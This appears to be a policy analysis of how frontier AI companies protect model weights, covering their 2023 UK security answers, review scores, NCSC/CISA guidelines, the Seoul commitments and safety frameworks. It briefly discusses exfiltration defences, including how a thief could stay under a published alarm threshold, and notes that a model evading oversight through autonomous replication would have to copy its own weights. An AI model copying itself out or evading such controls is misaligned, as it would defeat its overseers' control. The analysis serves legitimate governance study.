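DeepMind said Google was the first to introduce zero-trust architecture and to use fuzzing at scale. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to find failures, some of which an attacker could exploit. Google also runs penetration tests and has several red teams that act as attackers. The team that owns an affected system has to fix any software flaw found in it, and Google tracks the deadline centrally. For weaknesses outside the code, such as in who has access to a model, engineers with machine learning expertise propose a remedy. These weaknesses could include poor control over access to weights, although DeepMind did not give that example.

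The remark most relevant to weights is in another chapter, on capability scaling. Google DeepMind wrote there that it was building on its existing measures to harden its defences against the exfiltration of weights "that pose significant misuse risks". It explained that strong information security is often critical for a model that people could seriously misuse, because a dangerous model might otherwise spread irreversibly. The White House promise compared weights to trade secrets and did not address this harm to the public.

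DeepMind also outlined how it might decide which models need this protection. Before training a frontier model, it would assign the model to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models DeepMind had already assessed, leaving a margin for error. During training, it would watch for signs that the model was significantly exceeding the prediction. Some categories would require safeguards during training. For the riskier categories, DeepMind was considering safeguards that included "strict information security" and a review before anyone inside the company enhanced the model further.

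Under the scheme, if DeepMind planned a model that it expected to be about as capable as an earlier one in a high-risk category, the new model would start in that category, under the same strict security. If it turned out to be weaker than expected, the developers would have to persuade an expert committee to relax the safeguards, and the committee would look at tests of the model before deciding. Starting with strict security and relaxing it later seems the right order for weights, because a company can't recover them once they are stolen.

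Almost all of this was tentative. Google DeepMind said it was exploring the scheme and thought such methods were unlikely to be necessary for the models of the day. It did not set out the categories, the level of risk that would trigger strict security or the controls this would involve. The basic idea lasted, though, and every company policy compared in the original edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ties the protection of weights to what a model can do.

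### Rewards for finding flaws

Several companies also relied on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. OpenAI, Inflection and Google DeepMind cited theirs in their security answers, while Microsoft described its own under the heading on vulnerabilities.

| Company | Bug bounty, as described in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 to $20,000 for each finding |
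| Microsoft | Up to $15,000 under a new AI programme, which began with Bing; up to $100,000 for cloud products and $250,000 for platforms |
| Google DeepMind | Google's existing programme, extended to AI, with payments according to severity |
| Inflection | Closed pilot since July, with a wider opening planned before the end of the year |

Amazon invited reports of flaws in its AI products too, but didn't mention paying for them.

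Bounties find real problems, and Inflection reported that its pilot had already led to faster fixes, but they give weights only limited protection. Google DeepMind explained that its participants use their own resources and have the same access to Google's systems as any other user. Such participants might find a flaw in a public service that leads towards the weights, but they can't test what a trusted employee could do. They are also unlikely to spend a year quietly working through a company's network, as a state intelligence service might.

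The payments are also small compared with what a thief could gain. GPT-4 cost so much to train that a reliable way to copy its weights would have been worth far more than $20,000 to a malicious buyer. A bounty of this size mainly attracts people who would never have sold the flaw to a criminal, but it is still worthwhile because they may find the flaw before someone less honest does.

### The two shortest answers

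Inflection explained that testing a model before release contributes to safety only if the model stays under control, since people can easily use a leaked model maliciously. It added that leaks of a company's safety protocols could also be harmful.

Inflection listed its measures in one sentence, saying that it restricted internal access to data and code, had technical safeguards against unauthorised access, and ran its bug bounty. An inspector could check the restrictions, though Inflection didn't describe them or mention weights separately. "Technical safeguards" could mean anything from a password to a locked-down data centre. Inflection wrote that it could not disclose all its measures for security reasons, but that they were "competitive with the best standards in the field".

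The appeal to secrecy is partly reasonable, because a list of the exact products that guard a server would help an attacker. Knowing that a company encrypts its weights or screens the staff who can reach them seems much less useful to an attacker, and Microsoft and Amazon both published such information. A company could give more sensitive details to a security agency in private, as the catalogue suggested. Inflection did not name the best standards it compared itself with, and nobody outside the company could test the comparison.

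Inflection proposed that AI companies pool what they know about persistent threats, noting that many potential attackers could have serious cyber capabilities. If one company discovers how an intruder got in, the others can look for the same signs on their own networks. This is particularly valuable to small companies, which see fewer attacks. Amazon also intended to join programmes for sharing threat intelligence, and Microsoft was already exchanging it with others.

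Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* is shorter still, at four sentences. Anthropic described itself as a consistent advocate of stronger cyber security at frontier AI companies and called the security of their systems a critical priority. It hoped to encourage public discussion of how companies could deploy models securely, and to recommend regulation that would lead more of them to adopt strong practices. The page doesn't include any security controls.

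Anthropic described its actual practices by linking to a blog post it had published in July 2023. The post predated the UK's request and Anthropic did not add an update, so the answer did not cover anything the company had done in the months between. The government also hoped the answers would help companies share good practice, and the link made comparison harder because the post was a separate document written for a different purpose. Linking is still a legitimate way to answer, and a short page is not evidence of poor security.

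### Meta and published weights

Meta was in an awkward position because it published the weights of some of its most advanced models, including Llama 2. The UK government asked how companies ensured that "artefacts remain secure and can only be accessed by authorised and trusted parties", which a developer cannot do for weights it has released for public download. The White House clause had avoided this problem by covering only "proprietary and unreleased" weights.

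Matthew Gray, who reviewed the answers with Soares for MIRI, summed up Meta's answers as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points." Some resistance was to be expected, because the government had described secure weights as one of the foundations of a safe AI system and Meta's strategy for Llama 2 was to release the weights to others.

Publishing a model's weights also changes who can apply safeguards. Amazon offered Llama 2 through Bedrock, and Microsoft hosted it on Azure, where it had turned on its own content filter by default to reduce deliberate misuse and mistakes by the model. The filter applies only when people use Llama 2 through Microsoft, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it.

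Even so, a company that publishes weights has reasons to guard them before release. It may want to finish its safety tests, publish only a smaller version or not release the model at all, and a leak takes those choices away. One of Meta's models reportedly leaked in March 2023.

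## How well did the answers match the catalogue?

Amazon and Microsoft described controls that an inspector could verify for most of the catalogue's eight security practices, while Anthropic and Meta did so for none. The table below grades only what each company wrote under the security heading. "Specific" means the company described an existing, verifiable control that fits the practice. "General" means it gave a loose assurance or a promise about the future. "None" means it didn't address the practice.

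| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Inflection | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of systems and suppliers | Specific | General | Specific | General | General | Specific | Specific |
| Protecting assets, including weights | Specific | None | General | General | General | Specific | Specific |
| Staff knowledge of security risks | Specific | None | Specific | None | None | Specific | None |
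| Incident response plans | Specific | None | General | None | None | General | None |
| Monitoring how systems behave | General | None | General | None | None | General | None |
| Helping users stay secure | Specific | None | Specific | Specific | None | Specific | Specific |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security together | Specific | None | General | None | General | Specific | General |
| Controls on insiders | Specific | None | Specific | None | General | Specific | None |

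Of the 56 grades, 21 are "specific", and 17 of those belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large cloud businesses whose customers want to know how their data is protected, so they probably had most of this material already. The younger companies had less existing material to draw on, and may also have had less security.

Several grades are judgement calls. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both described teams that respond to attacks, but only Amazon wrote that it had incident playbooks and regularly practised using them. Amazon's grade for protecting assets depends on how it classifies data, because its one sentence on weights is only an assurance. Only Microsoft and OpenAI described an existing, checkable control on the weights themselves. Microsoft said it encrypts them, and OpenAI said it has a rule against giving a copy to anyone except Microsoft.

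Meta is the hardest to grade. It wrote that it used computing environments "appropriately secured for the level of sensitivity of the project", with physical security and programmes for detecting insider threats. For unreleased frontier weights, it repeated the White House clause almost word for word, promising that it "will limit access" to people whose jobs required it. An inspector could check that rule once it existed, but Meta didn't say it was already in place. A more generous reader might grade Meta higher on insider threats, because it described the detection programmes in the present tense.

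### Why a gap is not a refusal

Most of the companies wrote their answers before the catalogue came out on 27 October 2023. Anthropic's letter is dated 5 October, Meta's answer 20 October and OpenAI's 26 October. The companies were responding to the government's September request, which had nine headings with a short question under each.

The security question covered theft, damage, loss and unauthorised access. It did not cover staff training, incident plans or watching for changes in a model's behaviour, and these three practices account for 12 of the 20 "none" grades. The two practices closest to the question, on protecting systems and assets, account for only one between them. Many of the gaps therefore probably reflect the difference between the September question and the October catalogue, rather than a company's decision to leave something out.

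The UK Government wrote that it had "collaborated and engaged" with research institutes, companies and civil society throughout the catalogue's development, but it didn't say whether it had shown any company a draft. It's therefore unclear whether any company had access to the eight practices while writing its answer, and there is no public sign that Anthropic did on 5 October. Only Inflection's answer is dated after the catalogue, by three days. It has just one "specific" grade, but Inflection may have written most of it before the catalogue was published.

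The government's headings also affected where companies put relevant information. No company got a "specific" grade for monitoring, which in the catalogue means tracking a model's performance and logging what people send to it. The government had asked about monitoring under a separate heading on misuse, where Inflection described round-the-clock monitoring and "tripwire" systems that alert safety staff to unusual behaviour. Meta got "none" for helping users stay secure, but its answer on vulnerabilities listed several channels for reporting bugs and security concerns.

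In its answer on misuse, Amazon said that its Bedrock service automatically screens what customers type and what the models produce, but that it stores neither. The government had recommended logging inputs so that a company could investigate an attack afterwards. Keeping no record protects customers' privacy, which a company could reasonably prefer, but it gives investigators less evidence.

The dates don't explain every gap. The September question was explicitly about how companies prevented theft and limited access, and Anthropic's page answers it only by linking to a post from July 2023. In that post, Anthropic wrote that it was implementing two-party control, under which no one person can make a sensitive change alone. It was also implementing SSDF, a US government framework for developing software securely, and SLSA, a scheme for showing where software came from and that nobody has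 tampered with it. Counting the post would raise Anthropic's grades for suppliers and insiders, though it's unclear from "implementing" how much was already in place.

### What outside reviewers made of the answers

Two groups reviewed the answers in autumn 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their rapid review through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A group of 15 people, including AI researchers, regulation experts and at least one specialist in language model security, scored six companies on all 42 practices in the catalogue. A company got two points if its policy met a practice, one if it "maybe" did and none if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

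The other review, published by MIRI, has no scoring system. Nate Soares skimmed the answers and ranked the companies by how seriously they treated the danger of extremely capable AI. Matthew Gray read the answers more closely, gave his own ranking and commented on each company's security. Neither review covered Inflection.

| Company | Total from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Their comment on security | Gray's comment on security |
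|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | None | "Aspirational" |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | None | Takes it seriously |
| Microsoft | 75% | "Excellent" | Focused on short-term risks |
| OpenAI | 74% | Slightly weaker than other companies | "Decent" |
| Amazon | 58% | Particularly strong on data centres | Takes it seriously |
| Meta | 48% | One of the two areas where it lost most points | None |

Anthropic came first overall in the Cambridge review and Amazon fifth. In the practice-by-practice comparison on security alone, Amazon came first and Anthropic last. Both results can be right, because security accounts for only 16 of the 84 available points. A company with no points for security could still score 81%, which was a B on the reviewers' scale.

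Anthropic evidently did much better than that on security. It lost about 15 points in total, mainly on data controls according to the reviewers, and only eight points were available there. If that's right, it must have kept at least half of the security points. A four-sentence page could hardly have earned them, so the reviewers presumably gave credit for the linked post or for Anthropic's other policies. That seems fair to Anthropic, but it means the score reflects more than what the company wrote to the UK government.

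The scoring also gave vague answers substantial credit. A company marked "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, two percentage points more than Meta. OpenAI was about one point out of 84 behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so a different opinion on a single practice could have removed the gap. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, published the full spreadsheet and invited readers to try other scores. They noted that every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. Several of the security practices are also worded too broadly.

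Soares and Gray also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Amazon second from last. Soares thought none of the policies were adequate and would have given every company an F. He first placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind. Gray then argued that DeepMind's answers were as good or better under all nine headings, and Soares reversed the two, apparently without learning anything new about either company.

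Gray points out that keeping outsiders from stealing a model and deploying it safely take different skills. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most serious about safe deployment, but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. He said he knew about Amazon as a company, not about its AI teams in particular. The same caveat applies to much of the material from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, because a company can have excellent security overall while a research team keeps weights somewhere less well protected.

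### How much should a company publish?

Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from comparing answers like these. Unless a company resists the request or makes an obvious mistake, he wrote, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". He couldn't tell, for example, whether it mattered that one company's top bug bounty was larger than another's. Soares went further, arguing that companies should be judged by how they behave and not by what they write to governments. He wanted independent actuaries to assess the risk each company poses.

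The need for secrecy doesn't justify an answer as short as Inflection's, which the company defended by saying that more detail would help attackers. Microsoft published more while telling attackers little they couldn't have guessed. It described encryption and limits on access, listed the teams that defend its networks, named its programme for vetting suppliers and linked to public pages about its data centres.

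Secrecy doesn't explain Anthropic's page either, because the company had already named several of its controls in the July post. Anthropic's May 2025 report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, also describes limits on how fast data can leave its systems. OpenAI has also published a high-level account of the security architecture of its research supercomputers. Both companies evidently came to think they could safely publish more than they had told the UK in 2023.

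A company can usually disclose that a control exists and roughly what it covers, while keeping the exact settings secret. Suppose a company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second. Copying a two-terabyte weight file would then take more than 18 days, even for a thief who knows about the cap. But if the company also publishes the amount of traffic that sets off an alarm, the thief can stay just below it.

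The critics are right that this kind of disclosure proves little by itself. Microsoft wrote that it encrypts weights "where applicable", and an outsider can't tell which copies that leaves out. Readers can't verify a more precise statement either, but a former employee or an auditor might be able to show that it's false. They could contradict a company's claim that it encrypts every copy, but would struggle to disprove a claim as loose as Inflection's comparison with the best standards.

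Outsiders can sometimes test a precise promise without inside information. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a later post about Anthropic's safety framework, starts from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. It reads the framework as promising protection against corporate espionage teams, including teams at those cloud companies, and argues that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer responded with a note that the post's author found hard to interpret. Whoever was right, the framework was specific enough to dispute, unlike Anthropic's 2023 page. Naming the attackers a company expects to stop may therefore be more useful to the public than listing its security products, and it reveals less.

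The catalogue suggested that companies could give more sensitive details to security agencies in private, which largely answers the objection that disclosure helps attackers. But the public would have to trust that the briefings took place and that companies acted on the advice. A company could say publicly that it had briefed an agency, and when, without revealing anything useful to a thief. None of the seven companies did so in its security answer.

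Governments can also ask for evidence as customers. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic proposed that governments require two-party control and secure development practices from the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Many frontier developers rent computing power from American cloud companies, so Anthropic expected these purchasing rules to work much like market-wide regulation but take effect sooner.

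President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued within days of the catalogue, required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government who held the weights and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them, VentureBeat reported. This question was more precise than the UK's, and the companies didn't have to publish their answers. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in 2025, according to Fortune.

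## What did the Seoul commitments say about weights?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 mention model weights twice. Sixteen companies promised to implement a list of current best practices, including "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The wording is identical to the heading of the White House clause of July 2023. In the third of eight numbered paragraphs, the companies also gave security for unreleased weights as an example of how to keep a model's risks within limits set in advance. The list mainly extended an existing promise to new signatories. The numbered paragraph added something new, because the White House text had not connected the protection of weights to how dangerous a model was.

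### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Little of this came from the Bletchley summit. The UK government published four main documents there, and none of them mentions weights.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They listed cyber security among the areas where AI might do serious harm, but did not ask developers to secure their own models. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". This responsibility would cover guarding the weights only if that counted as one of the other measures.

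The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) consists of notes from the first day's roundtables. Michelle Donelan chaired a session on what developers should do as their models improve, and its summary describes enhanced cyber security as "a foundational measure for all frontier AI developers". Participants in another session observed that nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous abilities once it is released. The same is true of a stolen model, though the notes don't record anyone saying so.

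According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants welcomed the UK catalogue and "the detailed precedent it established". Several also suggested that the existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course.

The companies' main undertaking at Bletchley was to work with governments on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security and society. The statement recording this became the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Mistral AI and xAI took part in that session but had not made the White House promise about weights, and the testing statement included no such promise.

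### The secure AI guidelines of November 2023

The British and American cyber security agencies, the NCSC and CISA, published more detailed guidance within the month. Their *Guidelines for secure AI system development* came out on 27 November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI and RAND contributed. Amazon and Meta are not on the list of contributors.

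The 17 guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. In the one most relevant to weights, "Protect your model continuously", NCSC and CISA warn that an attacker can reproduce what a model does either by acquiring its weights or by querying it through an application. The UK catalogue had mostly discussed attacks through queries, so the explicit reference to acquiring weights was an improvement. But the agencies recommend only "standard cyber security best practices" to protect weights from being acquired.

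A neighbouring guideline is more useful: developers should control access to their models, and to the systems that train them, during research as well as after launch. They should also keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. The agencies note that this helps against attacks that aim to steal a model. Research systems deserve attention because researchers tend to want quick and wide access to new models, and they have the weights of an unreleased model before anyone else.

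The agencies also ask developers to compute a cryptographic hash of each model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the original to check for tampering. Hashing doesn't help against theft, since a stolen copy has the same hash as the original, but that match could help investigators identify a copy circulating online if the thief hasn't altered it.

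Weight files can also endanger the people who receive them. NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat weight files from elsewhere as untrusted code and to open them in isolation, because some file formats let an attacker run commands on the machine that loads them. A company that loads someone else's published model without isolating it could therefore let an intruder into the network that holds its own weights.

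Six of the catalogue's eight security practices reappear in the guidelines, some in nearly the same words, including those on suppliers, assets, incident plans and monitoring. The agencies had presumably been drafting the guidelines while the government wrote the catalogue. The two practices that don't reappear cover physical protection and staff screening, which are the responsibility of the NPSA, the UK's other protective security agency. The NPSA did not help write the guidelines.

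The guidelines have two limits as a standard for frontier developers. First, the agencies wrote them primarily for organisations that build products on a hosted model or use one through an API, and most of these organisations have no frontier weights to lose. Second, the agencies left each reader to decide which attackers to prepare for, reasoning that an attack's sophistication depends on the adversary. That is reasonable advice for a very broad audience, but a company that holds one of the most capable models in the world needs to know whether it should expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service. Like the catalogue, the guidelines don't specify this.

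Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post for the launch, that the guidelines build on the US voluntary commitments. So by the end of 2023, a company that had promised the White House it would protect its weights could consult official advice on how to begin, but the Seoul commitments don't refer to that advice.

### How the Seoul text fits together

The UK and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The full text is about two pages long in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

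The Seoul commitments open with their only dated task, which required each company to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France was due to host in early 2025. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly.

The text then lists eight best practices, which are the eight White House commitments of July 2023, condensed and in the same order. The companies adjusted some items, so that red-teaming, for example, now concerns "severe and novel threats", but they did not adjust the item on weights.

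The rest of the text consists of three outcomes, divided into paragraphs I to VIII:

- Outcome 1 is about managing risk. Companies assess the risks of their models (I), set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), decide what they will do if a model reaches one (IV), and keep improving their ability to do all this (V).
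- Outcome 2 is about accountability. Companies assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep to paragraphs I to V (VI).
- Outcome 3 is about openness. Companies tell the public how they are carrying out the earlier paragraphs, with some exceptions (VII), and explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII).

The promise to invest in protecting weights is in the list of best practices, outside the numbered commitments. The accountability paragraph covers commitments I to V and the openness paragraph covers I to VI, so, read literally, neither applies to this promise. A company has to assign staff to its thresholds and report publicly on them, but it doesn't have to do either for the clause that deals most directly with theft. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and the opening sentence could support a broader reading because it calls for companies to demonstrate through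 their frameworks that they are developing AI responsibly. But a company could still argue that it doesn't have to publish anything about the clause.

### The weight clause, word by word

The clause commits companies to "invest" in protecting their weights, but it sets no minimum amount and no required level of protection. A company could meet it by hiring one more security engineer, or by spending heavily and still losing its weights. The introduction to the list is firmer, because the companies promise there to "implement current best practices", but the practice they then name for protecting weights is to invest.

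The July 2023 White House text partly addressed this with a paragraph on access, insider threats and storage. The Seoul text has only the heading, without that paragraph. Companies that had signed the White House text were still committed to those details, at least for the models it covered, but companies that signed for the first time in Seoul had never agreed to them.

The phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" covers outside hackers and dishonest staff, the two obvious groups who might steal weights. It doesn't mention physical security, although a broad reading of either term could include locks and guards.

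"Proprietary and unreleased" limits the promise to weights that the company owns and hasn't published. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the product. If anyone can use a model through an app but the developer keeps the weights file, the weights are still unreleased, so the clause should cover them. Excluding them would be strange, since the models that companies already sell are among the most valuable targets.

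Published weights fall outside the clause, as they did in July 2023, and two signatories used the announcement to promote open release. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Nick Clegg of Meta promoting Llama 3 as the company's "latest state-of-the-art open source model". It also quotes Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, who said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

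Under the clause, therefore, a company should stop other people from releasing its weights but can release them itself whenever it likes. Only the numbered paragraphs could restrict that decision. Publishing a model is one way of deploying it, and under paragraph IV a company shouldn't deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its own thresholds. So a company could break the Seoul commitments by publishing a sufficiently dangerous model without breaking the clause on weights.

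The commitment to protect "model weights" doesn't cover other things a thief might want, such as the algorithms and training data that the UK government had asked about in September 2023. A rival with plenty of computing power might learn more from a company's training methods than from one finished model.

A definition at the end of the text limits the commitments to frontier AI in the UK's sense, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This includes the existing leading models that the White House promise had left out, but the definition sets no date for the comparison. As the best models improve, an older model stops matching them and is no longer covered, even though losing its weights would be as dangerous as before. A signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders may have no weights that the commitments cover.

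### Weight security as a condition for going ahead

Under Paragraph III, companies are to explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds. Its two examples of suitable measures are changing how a system behaves and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". "Implementing" is stronger than "invest", the verb in the list of best practices, because a company can invest in controls that it never finishes building.

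The paragraphs work together. Suppose, for example, that a company decides a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. The company can rely on refusals and screening for ordinary customers, but a thief could get around both. The danger from theft then depends mostly on how likely theft is, and the company can reduce that danger only by making the weights harder to steal.

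Under Paragraph IV, companies agree to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a much stronger commitment than a promise to invest in cyber security. If the company in the example concluded that it couldn't keep a capable thief out, it would have to stop, even if the model was perfectly safe when customers used it.

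Several things weaken the commitment in practice. The words "such as" make weight security an example, so a framework that left it out could still satisfy paragraph III on paper. Nobody defined "robust", and each company sets its own thresholds and judges the remaining risk itself. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, though they had promised to take advice from governments and other outsiders in setting them.

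The timing of risk assessments is another difficulty. Under Paragraph I, companies commit to assessing risks before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company could first test its model after training and find that its servers already hold weights it can't protect.

The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said models could pose such risks by meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model that replicates itself has to copy its own weights to another machine, so some controls that stop a human thief, such as limits on how much data can leave the network, would also hinder the model.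 This connection does not appear in the announcement or the companies' commitments.

### The three texts side by side

| | White House, July 2023 | UK catalogue, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Voluntary promise by companies | Menu of options from a government | Voluntary promise by companies |
| Models covered | More powerful than the frontier of July 2023 | Equal to or beyond the most advanced of the day | Equal to or beyond the most advanced |
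| Main wording on weights | Invest in safeguards to protect them | Understand and protect AI assets, including weights | Same as the White House heading |
| Specific measures | Limited access, insider threat detection, secure environment | Eight practices, from supplier checks to staff screening | None |
| Yardstick | The company's own most valuable secrets | What is appropriate or proportionate | None in the clause; "robust" in paragraph III |
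| Attacker the company should stop | Not stated | Not stated, though hostile states appear as a possible threat | Not stated |
| Link to how dangerous the model is | None | Yes, in the chapter on capability scaling | Yes, in paragraph III |
| Deadline | Immediate | None | Safety framework due by the summit in France |

The Seoul commitments do not include the catalogue's eight security practices. The catalogue's influence is easier to see in paragraphs I to IV, which closely resemble its chapter on capability scaling. In that chapter, the UK Government suggested assessing risks before development, setting thresholds, committing in advance to safeguards at each threshold and preparing to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Seven months later, sixteen companies had agreed to a version of each suggestion. For weight security, this was probably the better part of the catalogue to keep, since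 the scaling chapter contained the strongest passages on theft.

However, the companies agreed to a looser version than the government had outlined. The catalogue called for thresholds that different observers would apply in the same way, but the companies agreed only that it "should be possible to assess" whether they had breached them. They agreed to share further details with trusted bodies "as appropriate", whereas the catalogue had suggested telling the authorities whenever a model reached a threshold and again before release. The government had also wanted external verification, but the companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

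One likely reason the security practices disappeared is that a list of controls is much harder for sixteen companies to negotiate than a sentence about investment, and it goes out of date faster. Citing the NCSC and CISA guidelines would have avoided that negotiation and given newcomers a starting point. But three of the signatories came from China and the United Arab Emirates, and no agency from either country had endorsed the guidelines. That may have made citing them awkward, although there is no public sign that anyone proposed it.

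### Who signed

| First promised to protect unreleased weights | Signatories in Seoul |
|---|---|
| July 2023, at the White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023, at the White House | Cohere, IBM |
| May 2024, in Seoul | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

Nine of the sixteen companies were repeating an earlier commitment, so the clause mattered mainly because it added seven others. Of these, xAI is American, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung are from South Korea, Mistral is from France, and Zhipu is from China. Mistral signed four months after press reports that one of its models had leaked.

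Of the eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023, six were not among the first signatories in Seoul: Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most of them were not known for building general-purpose frontier models, which makes their absence less important.

On 7 February 2025, shortly before the summit in France, the UK government noted on its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that it had added more organisations to the list. It didn't name them in the note.

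Because the signatories are based in different countries, no single government is well placed to check the promise. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Details of how a company guards its weights fit the first exception better than almost anything else in a framework. Companies should then share these details with trusted bodies, "including their respective home governments". This default makes sense for security, because a company can hardly brief a foreign government whose spies it may be trying to keep out. But American officials might then hear about OpenAI's defences and Chinese officials about Zhipu's, with nobody able to compare the two.

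States are also among the most likely serious thieves of model weights. Companies from rival countries promised to protect their own weights, but the commitments include no promise by anyone not to steal weights from others.

### What people said in May 2024

Weight protection attracted almost no comment. The UK government quoted 25 people in its press release, including ministers, executives and academics, none of whom mentioned weights or model theft. This is understandable, as the clause was already ten months old. Most attention went to the thresholds and the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company couldn't control.

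Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed that promise but added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said that agreement on basic standards helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Both men supported the commitments, so critics were not the only people who considered them insufficient.

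Jamie Moles, a technical manager at the security company ExtraHop, was harsher. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted him calling the agreement "a classic case of empty promises" and its principles vague. He wanted clear restrictions that businesses could be held accountable for, and more dialogue with cyber security experts.

His criticism fits some parts of the text better than others. The promise to publish a safety framework by a particular summit is specific, because anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had kept it. The promise to invest in protecting weights is as vague as he says. Paragraph III falls in between, because its value depends on what each company wrote in its framework. The safety policies that METR compared in August 2024 went further than the Seoul text by committing developers to protect more dangerous models against more capable thieves.

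There is still a decent case for a voluntary text. No legislature has authority over companies in Abu Dhabi, Beijing, Paris, Seoul and San Francisco, and a treaty among their governments would have taken years, if it was possible at all. Wide coverage is especially useful for weights, because the public is at risk from the least secure company that holds a dangerous model, wherever it is. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto thought governments and the public could not see enough of frontier models to assess them, and valued the text for increasing transparency while leaving room for change.

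These endorsements come from a government press release, which was unlikely to include many objections. The arguments are sound, but they apply better to the frameworks than to the clause on weights. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare companies and press the weaker ones to improve, which they can't do with a bare promise to invest.

Four major developers had voluntarily agreed around the Bletchley summit to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. This record may be too pessimistic a guide to how companies would treat weight security, because they already want to guard their own property, and giving a government early access to a model is more awkward for them. But no outside body was in a position to notice if a company neglected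 its weight security, whereas the institute knew it hadn't received access.

Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. A spokesperson gave no date for legislation and said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global standards.

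## How did company frameworks turn the commitment into security requirements?

Companies tied security requirements to test results in their safety frameworks. METR introduced this idea in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Eleven of them cover weight security, though some do so in a sentence or two.

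### From a test result to a security requirement

In the more detailed frameworks, the company generally sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and writes down beforehand what protection a model past the threshold needs. If that protection isn't ready, the company holds back the release and, in the stricter frameworks, also stops developing the model.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April, shows the steps well. Google cites the UK catalogue as one of its influences. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model could cross one between two rounds of testing, so Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds". When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, Google can continue with it only after accepting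 the remaining risk. One condition is that the weights have the recommended level of security, or another level that Google judges adequate.

For misuse risks, Google requires safeguards such as refusals and user monitoring only before an external release, but it applies this security condition to further development as well. That seems right, because a thief can steal a model before its release.

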